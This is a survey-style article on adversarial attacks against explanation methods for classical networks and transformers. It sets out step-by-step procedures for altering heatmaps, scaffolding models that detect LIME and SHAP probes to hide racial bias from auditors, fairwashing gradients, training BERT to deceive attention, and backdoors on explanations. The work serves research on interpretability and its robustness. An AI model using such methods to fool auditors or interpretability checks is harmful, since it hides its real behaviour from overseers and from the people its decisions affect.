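# Adversarial Attacks on Explanations of Transformers, and How They Differ from Attacks on Earlier Models

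## How explanation methods work and how they are attacked

An explanation method identifies the parts of a machine-learning model's input, or the features inside the model, that led to a particular output. People use these methods when a model is too large to read directly. A pathologist may want to know which region of a slide led a classifier to the label "malignant", and a regulator may want to know whether a credit model relies on the applicant's sex. An attack on an explanation is a deliberate change to the input, the model or the data that makes the explanation misleading while the model seems to work as before. These attacks are closely related to the better-known adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly to make a model misclassify them. But an attacker who targets an explanation usually wants the prediction to stay the same, because a wrong prediction might reveal the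 attack.

Research on these attacks began in 2017 with convolutional networks, which slide small learned filters across an image, and soon extended to models of tabular data, such as tree ensembles. These two kinds of model, along with recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time, are the field's classical models. Researchers turned to transformers late. In *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*, Baniecki and Biecek (2023) tabulated 25 works on attacks, only two of which name a transformer among the models tested, and asked other researchers to fill the gap. They write $f(x)$ for the output of a model $f$ on an input $x$, and $g(f,x)$ for the explanation of that output. The explanation depends on both the model and the input, so an attacker can tamper with either.

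### Explanations of classical models

Most attacks aim at attributions: explanations that give each part of the input a score for its influence on the output. The simplest attribution is the gradient map, the derivative of the output with respect to the input:

$$g(f,x)=\nabla_x f(x)$$

In a gradient map of an image, a large value at a pixel means that a slight change to that pixel would change the output a lot. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives a two-feature example that helps distinguish the methods. Let $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2$ and take the input $(1,1)$, where the output is 1. Both derivatives equal 1, so the gradient map gives two scores that add up to 2, because they measure sensitivity rather than each feature's share of the output. Gradients are also near zero where the output has levelled off, so a feature may have raised the output to its maximum and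 still get a score near zero.

Integrated gradients repair this by adding up gradients along a straight path from a neutral baseline input $\bar{x}$, such as a black image, to the actual one:

$$g_i(f,x)=(x_i-\bar{x}_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(\bar{x}+\alpha(x-\bar{x}))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The scores now add up exactly to $f(x)-f(\bar{x})$. In the example, each feature gets one half if the baseline is $(0,0)$. If the baseline is $(1,0)$, the second feature gets all the credit, because only that feature changes along the path. Both results are correct, since each explains the change from a different baseline. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) designed the method in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* to meet two requirements that they showed most earlier attribution methods fail. Sensitivity means that a feature must get a nonzero score if it alone differs from the baseline and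 the output differs too. Implementation invariance means that any two networks that compute the same function must get the same attribution.

Relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output score and passes it backwards, layer by layer, to the input. Each unit $j$ hands its relevance $R_j$ down to the units that fed it, in proportion to what each of them contributed:

$$R_i=\sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} x_{i'} w_{i'j}}\,R_j$$

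Here $x_i$ is the activation of a lower unit and $w_{ij}$ is the weight between the two units. The total stays the same from one layer to the next, a property called conservation. Grad-CAM works on the last convolutional layer of an image network. It weights each feature map in that layer by the average derivative of the class score with respect to that map, then adds up the weighted maps. It then sets negative values to zero and enlarges the result to the size of the image, which gives a coarse heatmap.

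LIME and SHAP need no access to the model's internals. Both create many altered copies of the input, query the model on each copy, and fit a simple linear model to the outputs. The coefficients of this linear model are the attribution. LIME gives more weight to copies close to the original. SHAP chooses its weights so that each coefficient approximates a Shapley value, which game theory defines as the average change in the output when a feature is added to those already present, taken over all the orders in which features can be added. An exact calculation takes $2^d$ evaluations for $d$ features, so in practice SHAP evaluates only a sample of the possible feature subsets.

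Gradient-based methods thus depend on the slope of $f$, while LIME and SHAP depend on its values at inputs that no user submitted. Attackers have exploited both dependencies. Their success bears on faithfulness and attribution robustness, which people easily confuse. Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the model relied on, and attribution robustness is how little an attribution changes under the worst-case small change to the input. A method that returned the same heatmap for every image would be perfectly robust but unfaithful.

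### The transformer block

A transformer is a neural network whose layers use attention to mix information between tokens. A token is a unit of input, such as a piece of a word or a patch of an image. The network first turns each token into a vector and adds a code for its position. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and the basic block has changed little since.

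In each layer, the network computes three vectors from every token's current vector: a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key measures how well the two match. Stack the queries, keys and values as rows of matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, and write $d_k$ for the length of a key. Attention is then

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

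The softmax exponentiates the scaled scores in each row and divides by their sum, so every token gets positive weights that add up to one. Its new vector is the weighted average of all the values. A layer runs several of these computations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own learned projections, and joins their outputs. A small feed-forward network then processes each token separately. Each of these two steps has a residual (or skip) connection, which adds the step's input to its output. The base model of Vaswani and colleagues used vectors of 512 numbers, eight heads of 64 numbers each, and six layers on the input side. In a model that generates text, each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens.

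Transformers differ from convolutional networks in two ways that matter for explanations. A transformer computes new attention weights for each input, whereas a convolutional filter's weights are fixed after training. Attention also connects any two tokens in a single layer, while a convolution of width $k$ needs roughly $n/k$ layers to connect the two ends of a sequence of length $n$.

### Explanations made for transformers

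Vaswani and colleagues remarked that attention might also make models easier to interpret, and many people took the weights as an explanation. An attention map is the set of attention weights from one or more layers, read as an explanation. One can summarise the map by its attention entropy, which for token $i$ is $-\sum_j A_{ij}\log A_{ij}$, where $A_{ij}$ is the weight that token $i$ puts on token $j$. The entropy is zero when all the weight falls on one token and highest when the weight is uniform.

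Raw attention has an obvious defect. Above the first layer the weights no longer refer to input tokens but to vectors that have already absorbed information from the whole sequence. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout as a remedy. For each layer they average the attention matrix over the heads to get $W$, and allow for the residual connection by mixing in the identity matrix:

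$$A=0.5\,W+0.5\,I$$

They then multiply these matrices through all layers, which adds up every route from an input token to the final vector. To test this, they trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether a missing verb should be singular or plural, then blanked out the words of 2,000 sentences one at a time to measure how much each word affected the prediction. These effects had a rank correlation of 0.29 with raw attention in the last layer and 0.71 with rollout. The gain looks much smaller on DistilBERT, a standard pretrained model that they fine-tuned for sentiment. There they used input gradients for comparison, and the correlations were 0.09 for raw attention and 0.13 for rollout.

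Rollout also returns the same map for every class, and it cannot distinguish tokens that support a class from tokens that count against it. Combining attention with gradients addresses both problems. Each attention weight is multiplied by the derivative of the class score with respect to that weight, so a weight counts only if changing it would change the score. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2020) replaces the raw weight with a score from relevance propagation, which had to be adapted because the usual rule fails on two operations that transformers use throughout.

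One is multiplication. If a unit computes $uv$, the rule hands the full relevance to $u$ and the full relevance to $v$, so the total doubles (the gradient map's score of 2 for an output of 1, in the example above, has the same cause). Attention multiplies weights by values in every head. The other operation is the addition in a residual connection. Conservation holds there, but the scores can explode. If $u=1000$ and $v=-999$, their sum is 1, and a relevance of 1 splits into 1000 and −999. Chefer and colleagues rescale both parts so that the totals stay bounded and still add up. For each layer $b$ they then compute

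$$\bar{A}^{(b)}=I+\mathbb{E}_h\!\left(\nabla A^{(b)}\odot R^{(b)}\right)^{+}$$

that is, the gradient of the attention matrix times its relevance, entry by entry, with only positive values kept and averaged over the heads. Multiplying these matrices through the layers, as in rollout, gives the final map. For a classifier they read off the row of an extra token whose final vector feeds the decision. According to *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026), a review of visual explanations, the same three researchers later extended the approach to models that take images and text together.

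Gradient maps, integrated gradients, LIME and SHAP also run on transformers. A newer tool for language models is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that represents a model's internal activations with a few active features meant to stand for concepts.

### The types of attack

A threat model is a set of assumptions about what an attacker knows, can change and wants. Baniecki and Biecek classify attacks mainly by what the attacker changes, and give a formal condition for each type. In the table below, $x'$ is an altered input, $f'$ an altered model and $X'$ an altered dataset.

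| Attack | What the attacker changes | Condition for success |
|---|---|---|
| Input attack | one input, slightly | $g(f,x')\neq g(f,x)$ while $f(x')\approx f(x)$ |
| Model manipulation | the model's weights | $g(f',x)\neq g(f,x)$ while $f'(x)\approx f(x)$, for all $x$ in the data |
| Backdoor | the model, plus a trigger in the input | $g(f',x')\neq g(f,x)$ while $f'(x')\approx f'(x)$ |
| Data poisoning | the data behind the explanation or the training | $g(f,X')\neq g(f,X)$, or $g(f',X)\neq g(f,X)$ after training |
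| Adversarial model | the whole model | $g(f',x)\neq g(f,x)$ for some $x$, while $f'(x)\approx f(x)$ for all $x$ in the data |

For an input attack, the attacker must be able to feed inputs to the model but doesn't need control over it, though most versions require knowing the model's weights to compute gradients. Model manipulation instead suits a vendor who must submit a model to an audit. A backdoor has no effect until a trigger appears. In one example the survey reproduces, a convolutional network labels a photograph "otter" with or without a small sticker in it, but the sticker makes the Grad-CAM heatmap useless.

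Backdoors can also change the prediction. In a red-herring attack, the trigger changes both the prediction and the explanation, and the new explanation draws attention away from the tampering. In a full disguise, the trigger changes the prediction but leaves the explanation as it was. Data poisoning can change an explanation without changing the model. Explanations of a model's overall behaviour average over a dataset, so whoever picks the dataset can shift the average. In the survey's example, poisoned data makes a heart-attack model appear to rely more or less on the patient's sex.

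The conditions in the table do not include the person who looks at the result. Vadillo, Santana and Lozano (2021), in *When and How to Fool Explainable Models (and Humans) with Adversarial Examples*, argue that the choice of attack should depend on what that person can see and already believes. For example, a person may notice a wrong class if they see the model's output, but not if they see only the input. One attack they describe relies on an expert's mistake. A doctor has misdiagnosed a scan that the model classified correctly, and the attacker alters the scan so that the model's output matches the doctor's diagnosis. An explanation can make such an error more convincing.

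### The first input attack, step by step

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, set the pattern for most later input attacks. They looked for a perturbation $\delta$ that changes the attribution as much as possible, under two constraints: no pixel may change by more than a limit $\epsilon$, and the predicted class must stay the same. The attacker begins by choosing a function $D$ that measures how far the attribution has moved. Ghorbani and colleagues tried three. The top-k attack pushes down the combined score of the $k$ pixels that mattered most at the start. The mass-centre attack moves the heatmap's centre of gravity as far as it will go. The targeted attack piles the scores onto a region that the attacker has picked. The procedure is the same for all of them:

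1. Start from the original image, $x^0=x$.
2. Compute the gradient of $D$ with respect to the image, keep only its signs, and take a small step: $x^{p}=x^{p-1}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\!\left(\nabla_x D(x,x^{p-1})\right)$.
3. Clip any pixel that has moved further than $\epsilon$ from its original value.
4. After $P$ rounds, look back over all the images produced, discard those whose predicted class has changed, and return the one with the largest $D$.

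The experiments used $P=300$ rounds and a step size of $\alpha=0.5$. The steps do not constrain the prediction, which is checked only at the end. Because the attribution is already a derivative, step 2 needs a second derivative, which is zero almost everywhere in networks built from ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged). Ghorbani and colleagues therefore replaced ReLU with softplus, a smooth approximation, when computing the steps, and then tested the finished image on the original network.

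"Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile" reports attacks on gradient maps, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT (a relative of LRP), using 512 correctly classified ImageNet photographs. In one targeted example, the network still classifies the image as a trailer truck, but the heatmap highlights a cloud above the truck. The predicted class never changed for any of the photographs, and the confidence hardly changed. Integrated gradients was the most robust of the three methods.

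In this experiment's baseline, random noise with $\epsilon=8$ left fewer than 30 per cent of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels in the top 1,000, though it largely preserved the overall shape of the heatmaps. A low overlap is therefore weak evidence of an attack's strength unless it is compared with the overlap under noise. The deliberate attacks reduced the overlap far more than noise did.

Ghorbani and colleagues traced the effect to the second derivatives of the class score $S$, which form its Hessian matrix $H$. For a small perturbation,

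$$\nabla S(x+\delta)-\nabla S(x)\approx H\delta$$

A linear model has $H=0$, so perturbing the input doesn't change its gradient map. For the simplest nonlinear model, a weighted sum $w^{T}x$ passed through a nonlinear function, the worst perturbation adds $\epsilon$ times the sign of each weight to the corresponding input. The relative change in the map grows with the sum of the absolute weights, and hence with the number of inputs. Consistent with this, the small images in CIFAR-10 were harder to attack than the larger ones in ImageNet. In this simple model, the perturbation that changes the explanation most also changes the prediction most, which would make an attack easy to spot. In deeper networks these two perturbations differ, so an attacker can change the explanation without changing the prediction.

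### Curvature

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, showed that an attacker can do more than disturb a heatmap, and can replace it with almost any other. They chose a target map $t$ and searched for an altered image $x'$ that minimises

$$\|g(f,x')-t\|^2+\gamma\,\|f(x')-f(x)\|^2$$

The first term moves the explanation towards the target, the second keeps the output close to the original, and $\gamma$ sets the balance between them. In the paper's main illustration, a picture of a dog gets the heatmap of a cat. The paper repeats this on 100 images for each of six attribution methods, including integrated gradients and LRP, using the convolutional network VGG-16. No classification changed, and the median change in the output was around one thousandth.

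Their explanation is geometric. The inputs to which the network gives the same score for the winning class form a surface in the space of images, and the gradient at any point is perpendicular to that surface. An attacker who wants to keep the output unchanged must move along it. If the surface is flat, the perpendicular points the same way everywhere and the gradient map keeps its pattern. If the surface bends sharply, a short step turns the perpendicular through a large angle. On a circle of radius $r$, for example, a step of length $s$ along the circle turns the perpendicular by $s/r$ radians, so a tighter bend produces a larger turn. The curvature of a surface in many dimensions is described by its principal curvatures, which measure how much it bends in each independent direction.

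Dombrowski and colleagues turn this into a bound. Write $\lambda_{\max}$ for the largest principal curvature in size and $d(x,x')$ for the length of the shortest route between two inputs along the surface. For gradient maps scaled to unit length, and for a network with softplus units,

$$\|g(f,x)-g(f,x')\|\;\leq\;|\lambda_{\max}|\,d(x,x')\;\leq\;\beta\,C\,d(x,x')$$

The constant $C$ depends on the weights, and $\beta$ sets how sharply the softplus unit bends. As $\beta$ grows, softplus approaches ReLU, the surface develops kinks, and the bound goes to infinity. Distance along the surface also matters. On a crumpled surface, two images can be close in a straight line but far apart along the surface, in which case even moderate curvature allows very different explanations.

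The best evidence for this account comes from an experiment in which Dombrowski and colleagues smoothed the bends. They left the manipulated images unchanged, computed the explanations with a low $\beta$, around 1, and recovered the original heatmaps. This worked for all six methods, although the theorem covers only the gradient map. Later researchers built on the idea by penalising curvature during training. Still, the theorem gives only an upper bound, so high curvature allows for an attack but does not guarantee that one exists. The description of kinks also fits ReLU networks better than most transformers, which tend to use smooth units such as GELU. For transformers, what matters is how large the curvature gets, and the products and exponentials in attention contribute to it in ways that the theorem does not cover.

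### Fooling LIME and SHAP

An attacker who controls the model has more freedom, because real data occupy only a thin part of the space of possible inputs. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) proves that if the data lie on a smooth surface inside the input space, one can extend a function from that surface to the whole space and give it any slopes at right angles to the surface. Two models can therefore agree on every real input and still have quite different gradient maps on those inputs.

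Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, used the same freedom against methods that need no gradients. LIME and SHAP query the model on altered copies of an input, and for tabular data these copies look odd: LIME adds random noise to every feature, and SHAP overwrites some features with values taken from other records. A model that can recognise the copies can treat them differently. The attacker has a biased classifier $f$ to hide and a harmless one $\psi$ to display, and deploys the combination

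$$e(x)=\begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } x \text{ looks like real data}\\ \psi(x) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Slack and colleagues built the switch by altering copies of their own data the way LIME or SHAP does, then training an ordinary random forest to tell the copies from the originals.

They tested this on three datasets: COMPAS, with records of 6,172 defendants in Florida and their predicted risk of reoffending; Communities and Crime, with 1,994 American communities; and German Credit, with 1,000 loan applicants. In each case, $f$ decided on race or sex alone, while $\psi$ used a decoy feature. The decoy was an invented feature unrelated to race in the first two datasets, and the size of loan payments relative to income in the third. LIME ranked the decoy first for every test case in COMPAS and in Communities and Crime, and for 91 per cent of test cases in German Credit. For one defendant,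 the coefficient for race went from −0.42 to 0, and the decoy's went from 0 to 0.42.

SHAP was harder to fool than LIME. With one decoy, the attack removed the sensitive feature from first place in SHAP's ranking in 84 to 100 per cent of cases, but with two decoys it did so in only 67 per cent for COMPAS and 71 per cent for Communities and Crime. The attack on SHAP also changed some of the biased decisions it was meant to preserve. On real data, the combined model used against LIME reproduced all of the biased classifier's decisions, while the one used against SHAP reproduced 91 per cent for COMPAS, 80 per cent for German Credit and 75 per cent for Communities and Crime.

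The attack depends on how accurately the detector separates real inputs from the explainer's altered ones. LIME continued to reveal the model's use of race until the detector's F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, reached about 0.8, and then failed abruptly. SHAP began to fail at about 0.45, but only a very accurate detector hid race completely. The attacker also needs to know which method the auditor will use, because models built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP, and those built to fool SHAP worked against LIME only some of the time. Any classifier can serve as $f$, including a transformer, as long as the explainer's altered inputs remain easy to tell from real ones.

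## Three views of what transformers change

In 2023 it was still largely an open question whether these attacks work on transformers. In their survey, Baniecki and Biecek listed "AdvXAI beyond classical models towards transformers" as a research direction (AdvXAI is their abbreviation for adversarial explainable AI). They called for special attention to explanations of ViT, the vision transformer, and TabPFN, a transformer that classifies small tables of data.

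Two attack papers in Baniecki and Biecek's table name a transformer, one working with text and the other with images. In *Perturbing Inputs for Fragile Interpretations in Deep Natural Language Processing*, Sinha, Chen and colleagues (2021) swap words in texts before two pretrained text transformers, DistilBERT and RoBERTa, classify them. Brown and Kvinge attack explanations phrased in human concepts, such as stripes in a picture of a zebra, and include a ViT among their models. None of the 21 defence papers names a transformer, and Baniecki and Biecek list both attack papers among those that no defence clearly addresses.

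The gap was smaller than the table suggests, because the table omits at least three earlier attacks on text transformers. In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) trained models, including the widely used text transformer BERT, to put little attention on chosen words while still relying on them. In *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020) merged BERT with a second network whose gradients dominate BERT's. In *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers*, Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues (2022) replaced words with synonyms to change the attributions of the transformers BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. The survey started from the main machine-learning conferences and journals and then followed citations. Those citations could have led to two of the missing papers, since Sinha and colleagues cite Wang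 and colleagues, who cite Pruthi and colleagues.

More recent papers often test a transformer alongside an older network. *Adversarial Attack for Explanation Robustness of Rationalization Models* (2024) tests models that select part of a text as the reason for their prediction, using both BERT and a recurrent network. *eXIAA* (2025) tests a convolutional ResNet and a ViT. Such comparisons matter because a successful attack on a transformer alone shows that transformers are vulnerable, but not how they differ from older networks.

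Researchers hold three views on how transformers change attacks on explanations, though those who hold different views rarely argue with one another. The carry-over view is that transformers inherit the weakness of classical models. The difference view is that attention-based explanations fail for different reasons, so the old remedies do not help. The sturdiness view is that transformers resist these attacks better in some respects.

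### The weakness carries over

On one view, the classical attacks carry over to transformers because their mathematics depends little on the architecture. A small step $\delta$ changes the gradient map by about $H\delta$ in any function with second derivatives. The first half of the bound that Dombrowski and colleagues proved is similarly general. It ties the change in a gradient map to curvature and requires only that the gradient stay away from zero. The second half, which limits the curvature itself, depends on the network's design. Transformers with smooth units are even simpler to attack in one respect, because the attacker does not have to replace ReLU with softplus to get useful second derivatives. Text is harder to attack this way, since words do not allow small steps, but an attacker can search through synonyms instead.

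For a dishonest developer the argument is more general still. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* illustrates it with a bank that scores loan applicants by $0.9\,x_{\text{gender}}+0.1\,x_{\text{income}}$, so that the gradient map exposes the reliance on gender. The bank now adds a third feature, taxes paid, which always equal 0.4 times income. For every real applicant $0.4\,x_{\text{income}}-x_{\text{taxes}}=0$, so the bank can add any multiple of this expression without changing a single decision:

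$$0.9\,x_{\text{gender}}+0.1\,x_{\text{income}}+1000\,(0.4\,x_{\text{income}}-x_{\text{taxes}})$$

The derivatives are now 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −1000 for taxes, so gender looks irrelevant. The paper's general theorem extends this trick to any classifier. If the data lie on a $d$-dimensional surface in a $D$-dimensional space, the altered classifier's explanations can match a target the attacker chooses with a mean squared error of at most $d/D$ (after rescaling). For example, if images made of 150,000 numbers varied in only 1,500 independent ways, the error would be at most 0.01. The theorem covers gradient maps, gradient × input (each input value times its derivative) and one version of relevance propagation. It proves only that a suitable function exists, not that a transformer of a given size can compute it or that training would find it.

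There remain the explanations designed for transformers, and these are the subject of the survey's conjecture. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, extended relevance propagation to transformers after working out why gradient × input fails on them. In attention heads the cause is again the multiplication of weights by values, which both depend on the input, so conservation in general fails. The loss is worse in LayerNorm, a step that centres a set of activations and divides them by their spread. There the relevance $\mathcal{R}$ before and after the step obeys

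$$\sum_i \mathcal{R}(x_i)=\left(1-\frac{\mathrm{Var}[x]}{\epsilon+\mathrm{Var}[x]}\right)\sum_i \mathcal{R}(y_i)$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With a variance of 1 and $\epsilon=0.00001$, only about one part in 100,000 of the relevance survives. The reason is that doubling all the activations leaves the normalised ones almost unchanged, so the derivative in that direction is nearly zero.

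Ali and colleagues' remedy is to treat the attention weights and the LayerNorm scaling factor as constants while computing the explanation, and otherwise to use ordinary gradient × input. Baniecki and Biecek suspect that this extension of relevance propagation "might propagate the explanations' vulnerability to adversarial attacks", which other researchers had already shown on classical models. They give no experiment, but there is good reason to expect it. The attention weights are constant only within the calculation of one explanation. A different input produces different weights, so the relevance scores still vary smoothly with the input, and an attacker can differentiate them. Ali and colleagues describe their propagation as more stable than the plain gradient, but they tested conservation and faithfulness, not resistance to attack. The conjecture also applies to newer extensions of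 relevance propagation. *Revisiting LRP* (2025), for example, extends it to positional encodings.

### Attention maps are a different case

Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, accept the curvature account for gradient maps but call the robustness of attention-based attributions "fundamentally different". How fast a gradient map changes depends on curvature (second derivatives). An attention map comes directly from the model's normal computation, so how fast it changes depends on the first derivatives of the attention weights.

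One of these two quantities can change completely while the other stays the same. Suppose two tokens have the same value vector. An attacker who moves all the attention from one token to the other leaves the head's output unchanged, so the function from input to output may be perfectly flat while the attention map reverses. The usual remedies for fragile explanations are smoother activation functions, curvature penalties and adversarial training. These all act on the function from input to output, so they do not guarantee a steadier attention map.

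Mehrpanah and colleagues argue that attention entropy limits the attacker, because weights that must stay close to uniform can change only a little. They trace the problem to normalisation, the requirement that the weights in each row of the attention matrix add up to one.

Work on how to read explanations offers weaker support. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* points out that a convolutional network organises its evidence in feature maps laid out like the image, whereas in a ViT the evidence passes through tokens, heads and residual connections. This gives a reason to expect differences but does not show which kind of model is easier to attack.

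Mehrpanah and colleagues, who hold the difference view, disagree with the carry-over view only about attention. They expect the remedies to work much the same for gradient maps on transformers as on convolutional networks. Methods that multiply attention by gradients, such as that of Chefer and colleagues, fall somewhere between gradient and attention methods, although Mehrpanah and colleagues class them as attention-based. Their argument also assumes a fixed number of tokens, which suits images of a standard size better than text.

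### Transformers are sturdier in some respects

Ivankay and colleagues ran one attack on six kinds of text classifier: a convolutional network, two recurrent networks (one with an attention layer) and three transformers. The attacker sees only the predictions and explanations, and may replace words only with synonyms that are the same part of speech. They conclude that self-attention, the form of attention that transformers use, "seems to be more robust", though no architecture is clearly more robust when the explanations are gradient maps or integrated gradients.

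They offer no theory of why self-attention should withstand attacks better. The entropy argument could explain it. If transformers spread their attention more evenly than recurrent networks do, an attacker has less room to move it. The two papers also contradict each other less directly than their wording suggests. Ivankay and colleagues compare the attention of transformers with that of an older network, while Mehrpanah and colleagues compare softmax attention with an alternative inside the same transformer. Softmax attention could be better than what came before it and still be hard to improve.

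The other argument for sturdiness is that many transformers, including the standard ViT, use GELU and so lack the kinks of ReLU networks. The largest second derivative of an activation function measures how sharply it bends. It is $\beta/4$ for softplus and about 0.8 for GELU, so GELU bends about as sharply as softplus with $\beta\approx 3.2$. ReLU corresponds to an infinite $\beta$, and Dombrowski and colleagues recommended a value of around 1 for protecting explanations. By this measure, a transformer with GELU is much closer to the smoothed network than to the vulnerable ReLU network.

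The comparison covers single units only. Large weights before a unit sharpen its effect on the output, and attention adds curvature of its own.

### Where the views disagree

The three views lead to different expectations on six questions. Their proponents do not discuss all six, so some entries below are inferred from their arguments.

| Question | Carry-over view | Difference view | Sturdiness view |
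|---|---|---|---|
| Are attributions less stable on transformers? | No, about as unstable as on classical models | It depends on the type: gradient maps and attention maps can behave differently | No, more stable for attention and perhaps for gradient maps |
| Is softmax the cause of unstable attention maps? | No, any internal quantity can be moved | Yes, through normalisation | No, softmax attention in transformers should be relatively stable |
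| Does the architecture help a dishonest developer? | No, any flexible model will do | Perhaps, if the auditor relies on attention | No prediction |
| Do new kinds of explanation bring new weaknesses? | Mostly the old weaknesses in a new place | Yes, each kind needs its own analysis | No prediction |
| Is a changed explanation a wrong one? | Usually, if the prediction stays the same | Often, since attention can move without affecting the output | No prediction |
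| Do defences carry over? | Yes | For gradient maps, but often not for attention maps | Yes, but smoother units add little |

A fair comparison of stability needs the same data, type of attribution and limits on the attacker for both kinds of model, with random changes as a baseline. Even then, the models differ in size and training as well as architecture. To test whether the fragility comes from the model or the explanation method, Sinha and colleagues chose transformers that they expected to differ in robustness, including a version of BERT trained on adversarial examples. If more robust models have more stable explanations, some of the apparent effect of architecture may come from training.

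The claim about softmax is easier to test separately. Researchers can replace softmax attention with a form whose weights need not add up to one, leave the rest of the transformer unchanged, and see whether the old remedies begin to work on its attention maps.

Wang and colleagues observe that attention heads already run in parallel, so a dishonest developer can add the heads of a second, deceptive network next to the original ones. Pruthi and colleagues note that mixing information between tokens lets a model use a word while paying little attention to its position. But Wang and colleagues describe their method as generic, and recurrent networks also mix information, so neither observation is enough to determine whether transformers make deception easier.

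New kinds of explanation include the features of sparse autoencoders and the reasons that language models write for their own answers. An attacker may be able to manipulate an autoencoder's features with the same gradient methods used to manipulate heatmaps. A written reason is itself an output of the model, and the classical theory applies much less to it.

Most of these experiments measure changes in explanations, not whether the changed explanations are wrong. Ivankay and colleagues treat very different attributions for two similar texts with the same predicted class as a sign of unfaithfulness. But replacing a word with a synonym may lead the model to rely on other words. The new attribution is then correct, and the attack has exposed a weakness in the model. Baniecki and Biecek lean towards this interpretation of the first attacks on convolutional networks, which they say stem fundamentally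 from the network's own vulnerability.

Which defences would work for a transformer depends partly on where its curvature comes from. Mehrpanah and colleagues note that the benefit of smoother activation functions is unclear for a ViT, which already uses GELU. If most of the remaining curvature comes from attention, smoothing the feed-forward units further would remove little of it, and a defence would have to change the attention layers or the way the whole model is trained.

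## Input attributions on transformers and on older networks

Only a few experiments have run the same attack on transformers and older networks, and their results disagree. On text, gradient-based attributions were about equally fragile on every architecture. On images, the transformer's attributions were far more stable than the older networks' in one experiment and less stable in another, and the result depends a good deal on how the experimenters measured the change.

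### Why text needs a different attack

The small steps that work on images fail on text. A network turns each word into a vector, and an attacker who knows the weights can differentiate the attribution with respect to that vector. But a small step away from the vector for "film" leads to a point that doesn't correspond to any word, so the attacker has to replace "film" with another word, and even the nearest one may be some distance away.

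So the attacker has to search through a huge number of possible edits. Replacing nine given words in a 45-word news item, with 15 candidates for each, can produce $15^9$, or about 38 billion, different texts. Attacks on text try a tiny fraction of these and return the most damaging edit they find, which may not be the most damaging one possible. Text also has no natural counterpart to $\epsilon$, the limit on how much a pixel may change. Replacing one word in ten can go unnoticed or make the text absurd, depending on the words.

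### TextExplanationFooler

Ivankay and colleagues call the attack with which they compared six text classifiers TextExplanationFooler. They measure how far an attribution has moved by the Pearson correlation (PCC) between the old word scores $a$ and the new ones $\tilde a$:

$$d(\tilde a,a)=1-\frac{\mathrm{PCC}(\tilde a,a)+1}{2}$$

The distance is 0 if the pattern of scores stays the same, 0.5 if the two patterns are unrelated and 1 if they are exact opposites. The attack then runs as follows:

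1. Blank out each word in turn, recompute the attribution, and rank the words by how far it moves.
2. Take the highest-ranked word, skipping common function words such as "the", and look up 15 candidate synonyms in a published set of word vectors.
3. Discard candidates that are a different part of speech.
4. Try the rest one by one. Among those that leave the predicted class unchanged, keep the one that moves the attribution furthest from the original.
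5. Go on to the next word, and stop when the share of replaced words reaches a set limit.

The attacker is not allowed to insert or delete words, since that would change the length of the text. For the 45-word news item, the ranking takes 45 queries and each word after that takes at most 15, so the whole attack takes a few hundred.

Ivankay and colleagues trained a convolutional network, an LSTM (the standard recurrent network), an LSTM with a single attention head, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. Their five datasets were AG's News (news items in four topics), two collections of film reviews, a set of reliable and unreliable news articles, and Yelp reviews with one to five stars. The transformers were more accurate. On AG's News the convolutional network scored 89.7 per cent and BERT 94.2 per cent, and on Yelp the convolutional network scored 49.0 per cent and RoBERTa 67.6 per cent.

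In one example, the text is a news item that begins "romanians pitch rumsfeld on base location". The attack turns "rumsfeld" into "clinton", "location" into "places" and "romania" into "rumania". The model's confidence that this is world news drops from 0.99 to 0.97, while the correlation between the two integrated-gradients attributions falls to −0.07. (The first replacement is hardly a synonym, and such edits may change the meaning.)

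As a baseline, Ivankay and colleagues replaced randomly chosen words with randomly chosen synonyms, keeping the filters for function words and parts of speech. The real attack did clearly better than this baseline on every dataset, model and attribution method. They also randomised one step at a time, which showed that most of the attack's effect comes from the choice of synonym. Ranking the words at random weakened the attack only slightly, whereas choosing synonyms at random left it only slightly better than the baseline.

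The tie between the architectures on gradient maps and integrated gradients fits the carry-over view, but differences in size, pretraining and accuracy could hide an effect of attention. The candidate replacements may also slightly favour the older networks, because the candidates come from an adjusted version of GloVe, a set of word vectors that the convolutional network and the LSTMs use as input. A replacement is therefore probably close to the original word for those models, but it may be further away in the transformers' own word vectors.

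### What happened to attention

The transformers' attention weights were more robust than the LSTM's, which could partly be an effect of averaging. BERT has 144 heads (12 in each of 12 layers), and Ivankay and colleagues note that pooling them all would average out the changes in individual heads. The LSTM has only one head, so its changes can't average out this way.

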